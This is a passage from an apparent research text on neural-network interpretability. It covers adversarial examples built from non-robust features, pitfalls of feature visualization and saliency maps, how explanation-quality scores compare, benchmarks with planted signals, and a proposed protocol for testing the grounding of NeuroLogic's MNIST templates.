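A small change to every pixel can switch a hidden predicate without visibly changing the image. Suppose a first-layer unit has a weight of +1 on 400 pixels. Raising each by 0.01 raises the weighted sum by 4, as much as filling four blank pixels with ink. A template that records each pixel only as high or low would usually record no change.

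Changes of this kind can make a trained network mistake a dog for a cat, and researchers call the resulting images adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these images fool networks because networks rely on patterns that are predictive but too faint for people to notice. They define a feature as any function f of the image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an opponent makes the worst permitted small change to every image. For example, a feature with an average of 0.5 is robust if these changes can lower the average by at most 0.1, to 0.4. If they can lower it by 2, to −1.5, the feature is useful but not robust.

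To show that networks can learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Change the pixels slightly until a trained network classifies the image as a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Label the image "cat" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

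They chose the new class either at random for each image or by a fixed scheme, in which, for example, every dog becomes a cat. The test accuracies were:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled by a fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The last row is the strongest evidence, because if the new network had learned what dogs look like from images labelled "cat", it would call the dogs in the test set cats and score below chance. It can only have reached 43.7% by using patterns that people don't see in the images.

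Replies to this work have narrowed the claim without overturning it. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh traced a small part of the accuracy under random relabelling to visible features that the changes had slightly strengthened. This can't explain the results under fixed relabelling, where visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some adversarial examples do not involve predictive patterns.

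Different networks also learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images relabelled with the help of a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images, which suggests that those designs and the ResNet-50 pick up similar patterns from ordinary data.

The relabelling experiment weakens a common defence of priors, that they remove only inputs that never occur. Networks that had learned only from invisible patterns could classify unaltered test images, so some of those patterns do occur in real photographs. Olah and colleagues suspect that the fine patterns in unconstrained images activate units in ways "that don't occur in real life", in which case a prior that excludes them hides nothing important. Nobody has established how far these fine patterns coincide with the ones in the relabelling experiment.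 Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a prior which makes explanations more readable can hide patterns that the network relies on. Fel and colleagues accept something similar about their own method, writing that an image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs to reveal that a network uses a spurious pattern.

The evidence comes from experiments on whole networks that classify photographs. The experiments did not include handwritten digits, and they do not show how much any single hidden unit depends on invisible patterns. For digit networks, the nearest evidence is that ordinary training can produce accurate weights with no recognisable shape. For iris flowers, the premise is weak because the network receives only four measurements with familiar names. A weighted sum of them may be awkward to read, but a person could measure everything in it.

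### Whether the prior shows in the result

Explanations that use learned priors are the clearest case in which readers can't identify an explanation's sources. Olah and colleagues write that it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the prior. Fel and colleagues call it impossible to separate the two, and Görgün and colleagues give the same reason for avoiding generative networks. If an image generated for a "dog" unit includes a collar, the unit may respond to collars, or the generator may have learned that dogs tend to wear them. Simple conditions can have the same problem. The rule that Setosa petals are at most 2.45 cm long looks like a finding about the network, but its threshold is the midpoint of a gap in the flower data.

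Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for signs of this in ordinary networks. They began with the output units of Inception-V1, where each unit's meaning is known. For each class, they compared the activations its synthetic image produced in every layer with those produced by real photographs. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

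In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was roughly 0. Photographs of crocodiles resembled the synthetic crocodile no more than they resembled photographs of flowers or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore classifies the synthetic image as "crocodile" through largely different processing, which makes the image a poor guide to how it recognises real crocodiles. This result concerns the 2017 method. VITAL would presumably do much better on the same test, but that would be weak evidence because VITAL optimises its images to match the activations that the test compares.

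Geirhos and colleagues also counted silent units, whose activation is zero for every image in the ImageNet training set. These made up between 2.28% and 4.36% of all units in three ResNets, while Inception-V1 had only 11 silent units. In ResNet-50, 156 whole channels (sets of units that apply the same filter at different positions) were silent. Feature visualization still produces an ordinary-looking image for a silent channel. When they placed images of five silent channels beside images of five active ones, there was no obvious difference. A channel's image can therefore be readable even if the channel contributed nothing to any classification in the training data.

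Hidden predicates are safer in this respect because NeuroLogic selects them with real data. If a unit is silent, no example of the class reaches any positive threshold, and all other examples fall short of it. Purity is then 0 + 1 = 1, the score of a useless predicate, so the method would pass over the unit.

A unit that does respond to real images can still have an unexpected role, because its role in the network depends on its outgoing connections. Geirhos and colleagues give an example from neuroscience, a model studied by Lehky and Sejnowski in which some units looked like edge detectors, judging by their inputs. Their outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. A grounding that described these units as edge detectors could be correct about when they fire and still miss their function.

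Someone who controls a network can also deliberately make its feature visualizations misleading while leaving its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, as Geirhos and colleagues show.

### Why extreme inputs and monotonicity are not enough

One might hope that a prior about the unit would make up for what an image leaves out. Suppose we know that a unit is monotone, so that adding ink never lowers its activation, and we also know which inputs give its lowest and highest activation. Two simple functions of two pixels show how little this settles:

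| Input | Smaller of x₁ and x₂ | Larger of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Both functions are monotone, with a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so we can't distinguish them using these extreme inputs. They differ when only one pixel has ink, because the function that requires both pixels is then 0 and the function that requires either pixel is 1.

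Geirhos and colleagues prove this in general. They consider methods that predict a function's values from its extreme inputs and the values there. For any such method and any non-constant monotone function, there is another monotone function with the same extremes for which the method is wrong, at some input, about whether the value is closer to the minimum or the maximum. No method can guarantee a smaller error than guessing the midpoint, which is off by at most half the range. Similar results hold for ReLU networks, convex functions and even weighted sums of two or more inputs. For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ have the same extremes, but at (1, 0) their values are 0.9 and 0.1.

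The theorem applies only to people who know nothing else about the unit. We can read the weights of a first-layer predicate, and they determine its value for every input, so the theorem doesn't apply to grounding in the first layer. The theorem also covers all possible inputs, but a prior can rule some out. If the two pixels in the table always have the same value, (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, and the two functions agree on the remaining inputs. The prior then makes the prediction reliable for the data, but it doesn't show which function the network computes, so the prediction could be wrong for an image that violates the prior.

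### Stating the prior or training with it

Explainers don't have to hide their priors. Yu and colleagues list the constraints that each of their explanations needs, and feature-guided analysis begins with a list that anyone can inspect. MACO's prior is a fixed set of average magnitudes, which others can recompute from the same photographs or replace. A generative network is harder to describe usefully, because even with all its weights published, readers can't tell what assumptions about dogs and collars it encodes. They can still rerun the explanation with another prior and see what changes. Whether readers can see the assumptions behind a finished explanation therefore depends on how people present it, so explainers can do more about this premise than about the others.

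Stating a prior doesn't make the network conform to it, so Ilyas and colleagues recommend "explicitly encoding human priors into the training process". Monotone networks encode a prior about whether an input raises or lowers the output. Adversarial training encodes the prior that faint patterns shouldn't change the output, by training the network on images altered by the small changes, within a set limit, that most increase its error.

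Ilyas and colleagues work out the effect for two classes with bell-shaped features. Suppose the first feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and is independent of the first within each class. Each feature alone classifies 84% of cases correctly, although the second differs only a tenth as much between the classes. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1/1 = 1 for the first and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the second. A picture of these weights would show almost only the faint second feature.

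Adversarial training in effect replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ becomes smaller as the permitted changes become larger. With λ = 10, the weights are 0.84 and 0.73. They are now much closer in proportion to the visible difference between the classes, which is 1 to 0.1. The price is that accuracy falls from 92% to 86%, because the classifier makes less use of a feature that was just as informative. The loss is not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training finds one that is only accurate.

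Fel and colleagues note that visualizations of networks that resist adversarial examples contain fewer unreadable high-frequency patterns. Geirhos and colleagues suggest making units more linear, because people found units easier to interpret when the direction of the search changed less in its first steps. The correlation between the change in direction and the interpretability score was −0.36 for those first steps, but only −0.13 over the whole search, which was not significant. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

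Training with human priors is an option only for people who can change the network. Retraining NeuroLogic's digit network might well produce clearer templates, but those templates would belong to a different network.

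## Tests that separate the network's contribution from the prior's

One can measure how much of a grounding comes from the network without retraining the network. One can check the grounding against each predicate, compare it with the exact inequality, repeat the method on an untrained network or under another prior, or edit inputs that the grounding treats as irrelevant. Each of these tests misses something different.

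### Agreement with each predicate

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 held-out images are 7s and that the rule for a 7 is "P₁ or P₂". P₁ is true of the 50 sevens with a crossbar, and P₂ of the 50 without one. An explainer grounds the predicates in two pixel conditions, G₁ and G₂, which together cover all the 7s and nothing else. The grounded rule is then 100% accurate. But the counts for the first predicate could look like this:

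| | G₁ true | G₁ false |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ true | 10 | 40 |
| P₁ false | 40 | 910 |

G₁ and P₁ agree on 92% of the images, which sounds good until one notices that a condition that is never true would agree on 95%. The F1 score leaves out the images where both are false:

F1 = 2 × (both true) / (P₁ true + G₁ true) = 20/100 = 0.2.

The description "this is a 7" would score 0.67. G₁ scores 0.8 as a description of P₂, the wrong predicate. A grounding is doubtful if its score is low, or if the class label or another unit's grounding scores just as high.

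The choice of score matters a good deal. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores, including those used in 19 earlier studies. They took correct descriptions of units and spoiled them in two ways. Removing half of the labels at random made a description too narrow, and adding random labels until there were twice as many made it too broad. A usable score should fall both times. The table gives the share of units for which it did:

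| Score | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% |

Only five scores passed, including correlation and F1. Most of the others failed because they can't handle units that rarely fire. On output units, whose correct descriptions are known, correlation was also the best at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones.

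Inverse balanced accuracy appears to be NeuroLogic's purity score divided by two. Purity was designed for choosing thresholds and would be a poor way to grade groundings. In the example, a condition that covered 25 of the 50 images satisfying P₁, and no others, would have a purity of 1.97 out of 2 but an F1 of 0.67.

The choice of test images also matters. A common check is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, which doesn't distinguish "animal" from "pet" for a unit that fires for dogs and cats. The pictures that accompany NeuroLogic's templates and named parts have the same limitation, because they show images that activate the predicates. Even correlation failed when half of the test images came from the top activations.

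The test images should therefore come from every class and include altered copies, such as digits moved by a pixel or given an extra stroke. Alterations break some, but not all, of the correlations that a wrong condition may depend on, so even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the condition names the pixels the unit uses.

### Comparison with the exact inequality

For a first-layer unit, we can look beyond any collection of images because we know the exact condition. Take a template that counts both inked pixels on positive weights and blank pixels on negative ones, and suppose that every pixel is either blank or full. The weighted sum is highest when all positions match, and each mismatch lowers it by the size of that position's weight. If the template tolerates m mismatches, the lowest possible sum is

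(sum of the positive weights) − (sum of the m largest weight sizes).

The template guarantees the predicate exactly when this number reaches the threshold minus the bias. In the earlier 3-by-3 example with weights of +1 and −1, one tolerated mismatch gives 3 − 1 = 2, which is just enough. If the centre weight is 2.5 and the others are 0.1 or −0.1, one tolerated mismatch gives 2.7 − 2.5 = 0.2, which is far too low for the guarantee to hold.

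The inequality also shows how serious a disagreement is. If the template accepts an image whose weighted sum is just below the threshold, the error is minor. Real images whose sums are far on the wrong side of the threshold are strong evidence against the grounding.

The worst possible image may never occur in practice, so a failed guarantee alone is weaker evidence. The comparison also penalizes a condition that deliberately leaves out suppressors, even if it correctly locates the signal. Deeper units have no single inequality to compare with.

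### The same method on an untrained network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known control of this kind. Saliency methods mark the pixels that supposedly matter to a prediction. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that stays the same after all the weights are randomized can't explain what the network learned.

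Maps based on plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the input, did not. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been randomized, although the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original map. The method multiplies a gradient-like term by the input, and the input alone can supply the outline. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect especially strong on MNIST, where the background is zero. In a second control, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst could mistake them for real explanations.

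NeuroLogic's templates would pass the literal version of this test because they come from the weights and change with them. But rules built on an untrained first layer might also classify digits fairly well. Random units carry information about an image, and the method picks the best threshold for each unit and records an average of 1,636.5 patterns per digit. If rules from an untrained layer did classify well, the accuracy of the trained network's rules would be poor evidence that the predicates capture something the network learned.

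A finer control compares networks that have learned different things. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained groups of networks to distinguish cats from dogs. In the first group's training images, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second group's, it appeared on half of each, and in the third group's, it never appeared. The first group clearly relied on the watermark, since its score (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both animals.

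Five popular saliency methods gave similar results whether or not the watermark had been a clue to the class during training. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area. Whether the watermark had been a clue explained at most 3%. Someone who looked only at the networks trained with the clue would have concluded from the maps that they used a shortcut. That would have been correct but for the wrong reason, because the methods highlighted the watermark even for networks that had never seen one.

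The random-weight control can also mislead, because its results depend on the task, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows. When an image contains only one object, a good map and a meaningless one may both highlight it. In the paper's experiments, each image contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit and another the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. MNIST images contain a single object, so similar maps before and after randomization are weaker evidence against a method there than they seem.

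### The same method under a different prior

The prior that higher values mean more ink is easy to vary. If we replace every pixel value v with 1 − v, we can reverse the sign of its weight w and adjust the bias to compensate:

w × v + b = −w × (1 − v) + (w + b).

The unit computes the same function of the drawing under both encodings, so its explanation should not change. But for a fully inked pixel with weight 2, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives a credit of 2 × 1 = 2 under the first encoding and −2 × 0 = 0 under the second. Clark and colleagues also found in practice that the saliency methods gave the watermark substantially less importance when smaller numbers stood for brighter pixels.

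This test also separates the two readings of NeuroLogic's template rule. Reversing the encoding swaps high and low in both the image and the weights, so a count of all matches stays the same, but a count of inked matches becomes a count of blank matches.

Training a network on digits with shuffled pixels tests the assumption that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A template count doesn't use this assumption, so it should do equally well with or without shuffling. A method that averages 4-by-4 blocks should do worse on the shuffled digits, and the drop would measure how much it relies on this assumption.

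For tabular data, one can change the shape of the condition or the rule for placing thresholds. If two of the resulting explanations have equal fidelity but different content, as with the possible petal-length thresholds for Setosa, the network's outputs don't determine the part that differs.

Agreement between priors is less informative, because both may place a threshold in the middle of the same gap in the data.

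### Edits to irrelevant inputs

A grounding that mentions only some inputs implies that the others matter little. To test this, one can replace the unmentioned inputs with values from other examples and count how often the predicate flips, then make edits of the same size to the mentioned inputs for comparison. If both edits flip the predicate about equally often, the grounding has picked the wrong inputs.

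In the scanner example, x₁ contains ink plus lighting and x₂ contains only lighting. The predicate is x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and the proposed grounding is x₁ ≥ 0. With the same bell-shaped distributions of ink and lighting as before, replacing x₂ with its value from another image flips the predicate 30% of the time, and replacing x₁ flips it 50% of the time. So x₁ matters more, but x₂ still matters considerably.

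Edits work at any depth, which makes them most useful where no exact inequality exists. But like marginal Shapley values, they create unnatural inputs. Choosing replacements that fit the remaining pixels avoids this, but then edits can never separate two pixels that always match.

### Benchmarks with planted signals

Suppressors also count as relevant when relevance is measured by edits. This is correct for describing the computation but not for finding the signal. Researchers who want to find the signal have built datasets with a known signal that they inserted themselves.

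Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class determines two blobs on the left of the image. A distractor unrelated to the class adds a blob at the upper right and another that overlaps the signal at the upper left. A classifier can therefore use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left.

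The score is the chance that a method ranks a random signal pixel above a random other pixel, so guessing scores 0.5. LIME and two methods that shuffle one input at a time levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost perfect. Activation patterns and related methods approached 1. Some methods gave the distractor's own corner more importance than the corner that held only signal.

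In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the idea to non-linear problems. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks like those in Tetris. Four ways of linking the shapes to the class and three kinds of background give 12 problems, each with 40,000 images. They applied 16 explanation methods to three kinds of classifier and compared the resulting explanations with four baselines that ignore the classifier, such as edge detectors and random noise.

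No method was best in every case. Most did worse when neighbouring background pixels were correlated. With such backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all of them on two of the four problem types, one of which has shapes that move and rotate. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute the edge detector's success to the sharp outlines of the shapes and report that edge detectors lost their advantage on brain scans.

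A network may use only some of the planted pixels, so an explanation shouldn't lose marks for leaving out the rest. One XAI-TRIS score is therefore the share of an explanation's total importance that falls on planted pixels. An explanation that highlights ten planted pixels and nothing else gets full marks.

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype website that combines these two benchmarks and a third based on brain scans with artificial lesions. Researchers upload the code of an explanation method, and the site scores it on hidden test images. The paper doesn't report new scores.

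These benchmarks catch methods that highlight noise, but they are less suited to separating the network's contribution from the prior's, because the correct answers come from the data. A high score therefore shows that a method can find the signal, but not that it describes a particular network. In the linear benchmark, one could find the signal pixels without training a network, by measuring how each pixel varies with the class label. PatternNet, one of the top methods, also produced maps for single images that closely resembled its average map and barely resembled the images themselves.

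For hidden predicates, a better test would be to set a first-layer unit's weights by hand, so that its predicate is known exactly, and check whether the grounding method recovers it.

### A protocol for the MNIST templates

For the template rule, Geng and colleagues report only the accuracy of the complete rules, 83.44%, and none of the five tests. The digit network is small, and its rules use an average of 18.2 units per digit, which gives about 182 pairs of a predicate and a template. A full run would take little computation:

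1. Choose the cut-offs for pixels, weights and matches on the training images, then leave them alone. Decide beforehand whether blank pixels on low weights count as matches.
2. Compute the F1 score and correlation of each pair on all 10,000 test images, on copies moved by one pixel, and on copies with an added stroke. Score the digit's label and the templates of its other units as rival descriptions of the same predicate.
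3. For every disagreement, record how far the exact weighted sum is from the threshold.
4. Repeat the whole method, including the choice of units, on several networks with random weights, several trained on random labels and several trained on shuffled pixels. Record separately how often the rules give no answer, since NeuroLogic doesn't classify an image that matches the patterns of more than one digit.
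5. Mix templates from the ordinary networks with templates from those trained on random labels, and ask people to name the shapes without knowing which is which.
6. Reverse the encoding, convert the weights to match, and check that the templates give the same answers.
7. If only inked matches count, replace the pixels outside each template with those of another image and count how often the predicate flips. Do the same with an equal number of pixels inside it. (If all matches count, the template treats no pixel as irrelevant, and this step doesn't apply.)
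8. Include a few handwritten units, some that a template can describe exactly and some that it can't, to confirm that the scores tell them apart.

The second and fourth steps are the most likely to change the interpretation of the published result. If a template describes its own predicate no better than the digit's label does, it describes the digit rather than the unit. If grounded rules from untrained networks also came close to 83.44%, little of that accuracy would depend on what the first layer had learned.
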